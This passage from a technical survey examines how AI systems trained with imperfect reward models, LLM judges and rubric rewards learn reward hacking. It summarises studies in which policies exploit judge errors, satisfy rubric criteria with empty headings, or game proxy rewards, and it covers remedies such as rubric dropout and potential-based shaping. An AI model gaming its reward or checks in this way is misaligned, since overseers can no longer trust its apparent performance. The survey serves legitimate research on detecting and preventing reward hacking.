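In a larger test with 500 problems, the true reward raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so this policy missed an achievable improvement when it was trained on a judge instead. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points from the true reward, which could be chance. Its failure to improve under the 7B judge is therefore weak evidence about that judge's quality, but training under the 1.5B judge clearly harmed it, reducing its accuracy to 9%.

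The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked ordinary. In one, the policy had to add up the pictures that three people drew. It worked out each person's number correctly but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The 7B judge missed this mistake in the last line of a fluent solution and accepted the answer, which contained no text meant to persuade the judge.

Within a family of models, larger judges were harder to exploit, but size did not reliably predict this across families. Wang measured the share of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted at a fixed cut-off. At the start of training, this share was between 16% and 28% for all three judges. Late in training, it was 47% for the 7B Qwen judge, 76% for an 8B Llama judge and 89% for a 7B OLMo judge.

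Wang also gave the 3B Llama judge, which had not been used in those training runs, some of the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. Llama rarely accepted the ones from the smallest Qwen judge but sometimes accepted those from the 3B and 7B judges. A second judge from another model family can therefore catch many errors, but it may catch fewer of those that a strong judge misses.

All of these judges were small, and they answered in one word without working through the problem. Whitehouse and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first did make a policy better at mathematics, even when the judge was a copy of the starting model. Wang's results are therefore a reason for caution about judges that answer without reasoning, more than about judge models in general.

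### Rubric rewards

Medical advice has no final number to check. For such tasks, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed using a rubric as the reward. Each prompt comes with its own list of criteria, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets each one. If w is the weight of a criterion and s is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

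An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 2, but misses one with a weight of 3, scores 7/10, or 0.7. Another option is to show the judge the rubric and ask for a single overall score. Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards*, a summary of the paper for general readers, reports that the overall score consistently worked better.

Rubrics list the criteria a judge should use, and *Chasing the Tail*, an ICLR 2026 paper, found that they substantially reduced overoptimization. But some criteria are easy to meet without giving a good answer. One prompt in a medical training set is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Its rubric's criteria include giving the right ages, but also having a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and using each of two technical names at least twice.

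Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), several of them from the data company Scale AI, measured how much damage this can do in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on new questions and had both gpt-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. They did not use Claude for training because it costs at least 20 times as much per token.

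On the medical questions, Claude's score for the 8B policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while gpt-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, much of the policy's writing was repeated headings and placeholder lists. Almost all of gpt-4o-mini's errors were wrong acceptances. At step 600, by Claude's standard, it wrongly accepted 41.5% of the medical criteria and wrongly rejected 2.5%.

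### Rubric dropout

To counter reward hacking, Yang and colleagues remove a random part of the rubric at every training step. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing on steps where that criterion is missing. The judge still grades the whole rubric in a single call, so removing criteria adds no judge calls.

The judge must score all 16 answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, because training compares the answers with one another. If it scored one answer on the easy criteria and another on the hard ones, the scores would not be comparable.

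Suppose two answers each lead a third by 6 points of weight, answer A through one criterion worth 6 and answer B through six criteria worth 1 each. If dropout removes each criterion with a 50% chance at every step, both leads average 3 points. But A has no lead on half of the steps, while B loses its whole lead on only one step in 64. Dropout therefore makes the reward less steady for an answer that depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

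The table gives Claude's scores as percentages. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and questions | No dropout, peak | No dropout, late | 30% dropout, late | 50% dropout, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
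| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria removed, the 8B policy still lost 16.4 points on the science questions after its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the training without dropout at its peak would have produced a policy that scored 67.5%, well above the 57.4% that dropout preserved. But stopping at the right time requires regular grading by a stronger judge, because the training reward does not show the decline. That reward was about 98% late in the 8B medical training, with or without dropout.

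Nearly all the results come from a single training run. The exception is the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout, which was trained twice. The first run produced the largest medical gain, 3 points, but the second scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The 8B science gains of 6 to 7 points are more convincing because they are larger than the difference between those two runs.

Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the 8B model's medical score to 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Yang and colleagues also tried a method from *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gives more weight to the criteria the current policy can learn most from. It scored 27.0%, perhaps because these were also the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

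Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once. If ordinary dropout removes each criterion independently with a 50% chance, two criteria that state the same requirement both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so both disappear 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings, but the 2.8-point gain, for the 4B medical policy, is relative to the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. Block dropout scored slightly lower than the stronger run.

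Dropout can't add a requirement that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues treat incomplete rubrics as a separate problem from a judge's mistakes. Even a strong judge that applies such a rubric correctly may prefer answers that are worse overall.

### How good a judge needs to be

Training against a cheap judge doesn't always go this badly. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial rubrics, using up to 12 different judges. Three gold-standard judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the finished policies on a 100-point scale. On average, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, scored within 1 point of the best result from any training judge. Grading with Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude.

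These judges were mostly newer than gpt-4o-mini, which may partly explain the better results. Grading by the gold-standard judges was too expensive to use in training, so the best result came from one of the other judges, and a policy trained with Claude might have done better still. Some losses were also larger than the average. Choosing a judge by an even cheaper method lost 6.2 points on one set of medical questions and kept less than half of the best judge's improvement.

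Training against very weak judges made policies worse. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy performed much worse after training than before. Checking this judge's agreement with the gold-standard judges beforehand would have shown how weak it was. Its F1 score on the difficult medical questions was 0.54. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects criteria.

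Among better judges, agreement predicted training results much less well. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76 on those questions. The 8B policy achieved one of the best results in the study with Gemma as the judge, but a policy that started as a copy of Qwen3 8B finished below its starting score when Qwen3 8B judged it.

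## Which reward errors damage training and which do not

Judges such as Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B can be equally accurate and still train very different policies. Accuracy counts every error equally, but training moves a policy towards whatever scores high, so some errors come to dominate the policy's behaviour while others never affect it.

Suppose two reward models are each 95% accurate on 100 recorded episodes. The strict one gives five successes a low score, and the lenient one gives five failures full marks. An agent trained on the strict model can still earn full marks by succeeding in any way the model recognises. An agent trained on the lenient model can also earn them by repeating one of the five failures, and it will learn to do so if that is easier than succeeding.

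### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, A and B, that the two rewards rank in opposite order:

proxy total of A > proxy total of B, but true total of A < true total of B

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is not hackable. If one set of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy, the gap is at least 1 point, and counting the kitchen can close it by at most 1 point. The two sets may tie under the true reward, but their order can't reverse. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone (true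 reward 1) above the bedroom and kitchen together (true reward 2).

The first of these proxies is safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If the robot could also clean a room on only some days, the proxy could rank a worse robot above a better one. For example, a robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic every other day earns 1.5 true points per day but only 0.5 proxy points, while a robot that cleans only the attic, every day, earns 1 of each.

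Skalse and colleagues prove that, if a policy may choose its actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't change the result.

The proof is simplest for a policy that can toss a coin at the start of an episode and then follow either the best policy or the worst one. With the right bias in the coin, this mixture of the two can match the total reward of any other policy. Suppose that under the true reward, policy X is as good as a mixture with a 60% chance of following the best policy, but under the proxy it is only as good as one with a 40% chance. A mixture with a 50% chance is then worse than X under the true reward but better under the proxy. Such reversals are impossible only if the percentages match for every policy, and then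 the two rewards rank all policies identically.

By this standard, nearly every language-model reward is hackable, but the standard is very strict. One reversed pair is enough, even if training would never reach either policy. The standard also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to discover by optimizing the proxy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They recommend using learned rewards only to produce a policy, and testing that policy before relying on it.

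### A correlation that breaks

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the premise that people choose a proxy because it seems to follow the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward depends on everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the ramps onto the highway, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps never arrived.

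Under this definition, a proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. The policies that Wang trained with the 7B judge do not meet this definition, because they missed an achievable improvement in mathematics but ended no worse than they began. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable, and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

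Laidlaw and colleagues tested five tasks in which the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table shows the median true reward across five training runs. Higher is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with distance penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
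| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone made every policy worse than it was at the start. With a penalty for moving away from the base policy, training on the same proxies led to improvements, although the improvement on the pandemic task was small. The researchers report the best penalty strength for each task, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward.

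They also prove how much improvement a proxy can guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations of the rewards under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

D measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated from the ratio of the trained policy's probability of taking an action to the base policy's, by averaging that ratio over the actions the trained policy takes, subtracting 1 and taking the square root. If the trained policy always takes an action that the base policy took one time in 17, the ratio is 17 and D is √16 = 4.

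Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and training raises the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations. If D is 2.5, the true reward has risen by at least (2 − 1.5) / 0.8 = 0.625. If D is 4, the lower bound is (2 − 2.4) / 0.8 = −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. If a car circles a block all day, and ordinary cars spend one moment in 10,000 doing so, D is about 100. The proxy reward would then have to rise by more than 60 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

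The usual penalty for chatbots compares the probabilities of individual actions, while D compares how often the policies reach each situation. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over many doses it takes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising the change in actions did not clearly improve on the base policy in that task. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two approaches are equivalent.

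### False positives in visual rewards

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied errors in rewards based on the similarity between images and text. Their agents followed a written walkthrough, one instruction at a time, and received more reward the better their recent behaviour matched the current instruction. The reward models were versions of CLIP fine-tuned on videos of experts. The tasks were Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game; a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game.

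The researchers showed that false positives existed by altering correct pairs of videos and instructions so that they no longer matched. They played videos backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two tasks, or cut off the end of a video. The reward models still gave the mismatched pairs high scores. During training in Montezuma's Revenge, agents also earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

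The table compares agents by a score that combines their success rates on the steps of each task. Pixl2R is one of the two visual reward models, and the last two rows show results with the remedy described below.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
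| Pixl2R with remedy | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with remedy, plus novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents did worse with the added visual reward than without it, although about 98% of the behaviour the model accepted in held-out Crafter videos was correct. Those videos came from experts, so they contained little of the clumsy behaviour of an agent in training. Crafter doesn't isolate the effect of reward errors, however, because the fixed walkthrough also held agents back. For instance, it had no instructions for dealing with a zombie attack.

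Huang and colleagues simulated reward models in Montezuma's Revenge, using the game's record of the agent's position, to separate the effect of false positives from that of other faults. All the agents in this table also received a novelty bonus.

| Simulated reward | Learning speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct steps, in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Also small rewards for coming near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
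| Steps rewarded in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The researchers treat the first row as a reward model that misses every success. By that comparison, the misses did almost no harm, while false positives did severe damage. When agents could earn rewards without following the instructions in order, they kept walking to the final door to collect the reward for the last instruction, without having fetched the key.

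But missed successes did little harm here because agents could solve the task with the novelty bonus alone. Without that bonus, agents with no simulated reward, which amounts to missing every success, never reached the goal, while agents rewarded for correct steps always did. Missed successes also did serious harm in Kwon and colleagues' negotiations, where the supervised reward model answered "No" so often that its agents had almost nothing to learn from. Huang and colleagues also compared the two errors more evenly, by removing rewards from a share of the correct places or adding small one-off rewards to the same share of the map, and found that false positives still did more harm.

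False positives tend to do more damage than missed successes because the agent's behaviour amplifies them. After a missed success, the agent gets no reward but may find another success later. A false positive draws it back to the same place, where it collects more unearned reward and has less time to explore. Huang and colleagues support this with a proof that rewards used as estimates of future success can mislead the agent only to a limited extent if no estimate is too high. A single estimate that is too high removes that guarantee. The proof compares only upper limits on the damage, so a particular false positive may still do less damage than a particular missed success.

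#### A stricter reward

Their remedy, BiMI, replaces the continuous similarity score with a single reward for each instruction. The researchers set a threshold that about 90% of known successes pass, and anything below it earns nothing. They then subtract the share of recent moments in which the instruction had appeared complete:

reward = 1 − share of moments above the threshold

If the model detects "climb the ladder" in 30% of all moments, completing that instruction earns only 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Motif's division by message counts similarly reduces the reward for things that happen suspiciously often. The subtraction works badly when repetition is necessary. In Crafter, the agent must drink water repeatedly to survive, and the subtraction made it perform worse.

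The remedy tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid. But adding the corrected visual reward to a novelty bonus clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge (0.267, against 0.174 for the bonus alone). It made little difference in Minigrid and made results much worse in Crafter.

Later experiments found similar damage from RoboReward's scores on a real robot arm and from Wang's mathematics judges. According to work from 2026, a false positive doesn't always harm training. Its effect depends on how often the policy already produces the wrongly rewarded behaviour and on whether the score is above the policy's average.

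### How each output attracts probability

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out this dependence for language models. They analyse a policy that receives one prompt and chooses from a fixed list of outputs. The policy keeps a number for each output and converts these numbers into probabilities. Training changes the numbers in small steps. In the simplest case, where learning about one output reveals nothing about the others, each number grows at the rate

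push = probability of the output × (its reward − mean reward)

An output becomes more likely only if its reward is above the policy's current average, and the probability of a common output rises much faster than that of a rare one. Suppose a policy can give three answers, and a faulty proxy gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0 instead of 0.5.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push from true reward | Proxy reward | Push from proxy |
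|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0069 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.114 | 0 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 0.39 | 0 | −0.121 | 0 | −0.004 |

The mean true reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.31. The best answer's reward is 0.69 above the mean, but its push is only 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069. The mediocre answer's reward is 0.19 above the mean, and its push is 0.60 × 0.19 = 0.114, more than 16 times as large. The mediocre answer gains so much faster that the probability of the best answer falls at first, even though the reward is correct.

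Suppose training on the true reward has brought the three probabilities to 0.005, 0.985 and 0.010. The mean reward is 0.4975, and the pushes on the best and the mediocre answer are both about 0.0025. The policy almost always gives the mediocre answer and changes very slowly. Under the faulty proxy, the mean reward starts at 0.01, and only the best answer is above it. The policy moves towards the best answer from the beginning, although the proxy gives the wrong reward to 60% of the policy's answers.

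Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error. They prove that if the best output is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on such a proxy. The proxy can help without being better at identifying good answers, as long as it keeps the policy from getting stuck on an answer that is common and good but not the best.

#### Benign and harmful errors

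Other errors are benign. If a bad output gets the wrong score, but one still below the policy's average, training continues to make that output less likely. Scoring the best output below the average would be harmful, because the policy would learn to avoid it.

Errors on very rare outputs also do little harm, but only for a limited time. The proof requires the starting probability of these outputs to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is negligible in a short run may matter in a long one. The proof also assumes that the similarity between outputs is fixed, whereas a real language model that finds one deceptive answer may learn a general method of writing them.

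In the familiar kind of harmful error, a bad output scores higher than the best one. But a bad output can also damage training when it scores lower than the best one. Two faulty proxies for the three answers in the example illustrate this.

| | Best answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proxy P | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Proxy Q | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

P and Q both score the bad answer above the mediocre one and rank the other two pairs correctly, so each has a ranking accuracy of two in three. Under P, the mean reward is 0.0139, and only the best answer gains. Under Q, the mean is 0.661. The bad answer has a push of 0.093, compared with 0.003 for the best, and the mediocre answer becomes less likely. The policy's true reward falls at first, and the policy may give the bad answer for a long time even though Q scores the best answer highest.

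#### Partial credit

The same reasoning applies to partial credit in rubric rewards. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, for example to start the response with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the model followed both.

When one of the two instructions was much easier at the start, giving half points for following only one could lead the policy to learn just the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward could teach both, but in about half of the runs the policy learned neither, because it rarely produced a fully correct response to learn from. When the policy was about equally likely to follow either instruction at first, both rewards tended to work well.

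Partial credit can help when earning it leads the policy towards full success. In the robot simulations of Lee and colleagues, a learned progress score trained better policies than a learned success score, and moving an object halfway to its target usually leads towards putting it there. Starting with a verb, by contrast, does not help with the alphabet. The theory makes a similar distinction. When the mediocre output and the best one are alike, learning the mediocre output can also raise the probability of the best, and withholding credit for the mediocre output may prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one.

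### Accuracy that weighs errors by harm

Shang and colleagues used the theory to change how they evaluate reward models. Their harm-aware accuracy is ordinary ranking accuracy, except that it does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average for that prompt.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a 2 and a worse answer a 3. This counts as an error under ordinary accuracy. Under harm-aware accuracy, it counts as an error if the policy's own answers average 1, but not if they average 5, because training will then push both answers down. Harm-aware accuracy therefore depends on the policy, and calculating it requires sample answers from that policy.

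The researchers tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. For most of the language models, harm-aware accuracy predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually sacrificed less of the possible improvement than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. But harm-aware accuracy's rank correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

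Two of the 13 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on the training prompts, 82.8% for InternLM2 1.8B and 82.6% for a 1.7B version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The change in true reward after training, given in the table, shows how much the measures failed to capture.

| Policy | Trained with InternLM2 | Trained with Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.945 | +0.390 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.220 | +0.272 |
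| OLMo 2 1B | +0.281 | +0.241 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.969 | +2.203 |

Training with InternLM2 severely damaged two policies, but it improved OLMo more than any of the other 12 reward models did. A GPT-4 judge also detected the damage, so it was not an artifact of ArmoRM. The judge preferred the trained Llama 1B's answers to the original model's in 0.9% of cases after training with InternLM2, and in 70.4% after training with Skywork. Harm-aware accuracy also failed to predict the damage. Calculated for Llama 1B, it was 0.850 for InternLM2 and 0.852 for Skywork.

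Across the 13 models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results of training much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. InternLM2 got 46.7% on RewardBench 2 when ArmoRM supplied the correct rankings, which would have been a reason to suspect it. But a reward model built on Gemma 2B got only 38.7% and still raised Llama 1B's true reward by 0.403.

The low correlations partly reflect the choice of reward models. With Llama 1B, the 12 reward models other than InternLM2 raised the true reward by 0.35 to 0.46, so there was little difference between them to predict. InternLM2's failure mattered far more than how the others ranked, but a rank correlation gives it no special weight.

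### Does accuracy on recorded behaviour predict the trained agent?

Lee and colleagues found that a reward model's performance on a fixed test set largely predicts how well it works in training robots, with a correlation of 0.83. Liu and colleagues found that a judge's agreement on a fixed test set did not predict how well it would work in training, and Shang and colleagues' results support Liu's conclusion. No study has separately tested the possible reasons for the disagreement, but existing experiments make some more plausible than others.

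#### Length of training

Longer training gives a policy more time to find errors in the reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on weak judges improved before they declined, so a shorter run would have made those judges look much better. Shang's proof about rare outputs leads to the same expectation.

But training length can't be the whole explanation. Shang and colleagues trained for only two passes through the prompts, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training with InternLM2 as the reward model still ruined two policies. The number of steps also seems to matter mainly because more steps move the policy further from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty that slowed this movement worked like stopping early.

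#### Freedom of the output space

A robot arm with one drawer in front of it has fewer ways to fail than a chatbot, which can write almost anything, including text meant to influence its judge. A modest test set can include most of the robot's possible failures. Theorems by Skalse and colleagues are consistent with this difference. They show that for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but that no such proxy exists once policies may choose their actions at random.

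Training can also fail without the freedom to write strange text. The wrong answers that Wang's judges accepted were ordinary arithmetic with a mistake in it. Huang's agents had only a game's controls, but they still found rewards for falling off cliffs. Even a few controls allow a huge number of trajectories when episodes are long, so the number of possible trajectories measures freedom better than the number of actions. Lee's robot tasks were short, and training started from a policy already trained on demonstrations, which kept most behaviour close to the reward model's training data.

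#### Distance from the starting policy

The factor with the best evidence is how far training moves the policy from its starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the proxy reward, the starting policy and the task the same, and changed only the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Without the penalty, the chatbot's true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16, and with it the true reward rose to 16.94. The proxy's accuracy on the starting policy's answers was the same in both cases, so that accuracy couldn't have predicted which policy would improve.

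Distance from the original model would also explain why Malik and colleagues' benchmark predicted results so much better for best-of-16 selection than for reinforcement learning. In best-of-16 selection, the original model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. By the formula in Gao's study, this moves the policy by a KL of only log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. Reinforcement learning can move it further, to answers that the original model would almost never write.

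Distance still doesn't explain why the InternLM2 reward model had opposite effects on different small language models under the same training settings. The starting policy must matter, because it determines which of the reward model's errors training is likely to encounter. Whitehouse and colleagues' judge likewise helped only after it was trained on answers from the policy it would reward.

#### How different the reward models are

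The studies also differed in the reward models they compared. Lee and colleagues used versions of one model, from untrained to fully trained, which varied widely in accuracy and probably shared many of the same faults. Liu and Shang compared separately trained models, many of which had similar accuracy but different faults. A high correlation is much easier to obtain when accuracy varies widely and the models share faults. Malik's and Plesner's results fit this explanation. In both studies, very weak reward models or judges led to weak policies, but accuracy was little help in choosing among the better ones.

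A test on recorded behaviour is therefore useful for rejecting a bad reward model, particularly if the records come from the policy that the model will be used to train. To choose among the models that pass, researchers have to repeat the test on the policy's behaviour later in training. In Wang's training runs, three judges accepted fairly similar shares of a policy's wrong answers at the start but very different shares by the end.

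## Keeping a true reward and adding the model's judgement to it

A faulty reward does the most damage when it alone decides which policy scores best. Many tasks can avoid this because they already have a reliable success signal. For example, a simulator can detect that a drawer is open, and a game can detect that the player has reached the exit. But an untrained agent almost never succeeds, so it learns little from this signal. A designer can either replace the signal with a language model's judgement or keep it and use the judgement to give the agent feedback between successes.

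Keeping the true reward is not enough by itself, and much depends on how the designer adds the model's judgement to it. Motif's agents learned to hallucinate the oracle while training on the sum of the game's reward and the model's. Huang's agents did worse with a visual reward added to the game's reward than with the game's reward alone. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* points out that every added term is another way for the reward to diverge from the task.

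### Rewarding the change in progress

Suppose a function Φ, called the potential, gives every state a progress score between 0 and 1. A plain bonus adds the score of each state the agent enters to its reward. An agent that moves from progress 0 to 0.5 and back then collects 0.5 on every round. If success gives a reward of 1, two rounds give as much as finishing the task, and a hundred rounds give 50. Randløv and Alstrøm saw a similar problem in 1998 when they rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again each time.

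Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999, pays for the change in progress instead:

extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Without discounting, γ is 1. The agent now gets 0.5 for moving forward and −0.5 for moving back, so a round earns nothing. The same cancellation happens on any path. If the agent passes through states 0, 1, 2 and so on up to T, the extra rewards add up to

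(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

The Φ of each state in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. They still cancel with discounting, and the sum is γ^T × Φ_T − Φ₀.

That leaves the potentials of the first and last states. The agent can influence only the last state, so Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, stress that when episodes have limited length, the potential must be zero in every state where an episode ends.

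For example, suppose policy A succeeds in 50% of episodes and ends the rest at progress 0, while policy B succeeds in 40% and ends the rest at progress 0.9. A successful episode earns 1 for success and ends at progress 1. If the agent keeps its final progress as reward, A averages 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and B averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.34, so the worse policy scores higher. If the final progress is instead set to zero in every episode, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.4, the same as under the success signal alone.

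Under that condition, shaping changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, so the shaped reward ranks all policies in the same order as the success signal. If the success signal is the true reward, the shaped reward therefore meets even the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues for a reward that an agent can't hack.

### What the theorem does not cover

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, summarises Ng and colleagues' theorem that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate. The potential can also change during training, as Müller and Kudenko note, so a system can keep improving its progress score as the agent reaches new situations.

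But the theorem concerns the best policy, and training may stop long before the agent finds it. Suppose an agent must fetch a key from behind it to open a door in front of it, and Φ measures closeness to the door. Every step towards the key reduces the agent's reward. Fetching the key is still the best policy, but the agent may take longer to discover this than it would without Φ.

The choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the agent estimates the future reward for each action in each state and corrects these estimates with experience. Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates and then training on the original reward alone. A language model's progress score, used as Φ, therefore acts as a first guess, which saves time if it is good and costs the agent time to correct if it is bad. When the agent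 has to find a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

### A progress function written by GPT-4o

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write the potential as a program. Their system, PRM4RL, asks for this once per task:

1. GPT-4o splits the task into subtasks. For moving an object, these are "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object".
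2. It writes a detector, a function that works out from the simulator's variables which subtask the robot is on.
3. It writes a progress function, which returns the number of finished subtasks plus the completed fraction of the current one. A robot that has carried the object halfway to the goal has a progress of 2.5.

The reward at each step is the change in progress, as in the shaping formula, plus a bonus when the task succeeds. The policy also receives the name of the current subtask, encoded as numbers.

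Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World simulator and five from ManiSkill, with five training runs per method. They compared it with Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the whole reward as code, and with the dense rewards that experts had written for the simulators. PRM4RL did best on nearly all the tasks. On two of the hardest, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the researchers reported success rates of nearly 100% for PRM4RL's agents and below 15% for the baseline methods.

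The expert rewards are among the study's baselines, so PRM4RL seems to beat them by about 85 percentage points on these two tasks. However, the paper gives the 15% figure in a passage about earlier language-model methods, and it may refer only to those. Outperforming an expert's dense reward, which is itself a proxy, means that GPT-4o's progress function was a better guide to success within the same amount of training. This is possible because the success bonus still defined the goal.

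PRM4RL's agents received the subtask names as an extra input, which could have explained their lead. To check, the researchers gave the names to agents trained on the experts' rewards in Meta-World. In most cases the names made little difference to these agents, which still did much worse than PRM4RL's. PRM4RL's agents learned more slowly without the names but still outperformed Text2Reward's. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the reward.

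Rewarding partial progress within a subtask also sped up learning. The researchers compared their method with an adapted version of ELLM, an earlier method, which had the same subtask names and detector but rewarded only completed subtasks. Its agents learned considerably more slowly. The researchers trained no agents on the final success bonus alone, so the study doesn't show how much the progress function helped beyond that bonus.

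#### When progress itself is the reward

Zhang and colleagues also tested using the progress score directly as the reward, without shaping. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept increasing. This is reward hacking, and shaping prevented it with the same progress functions from GPT-4o.

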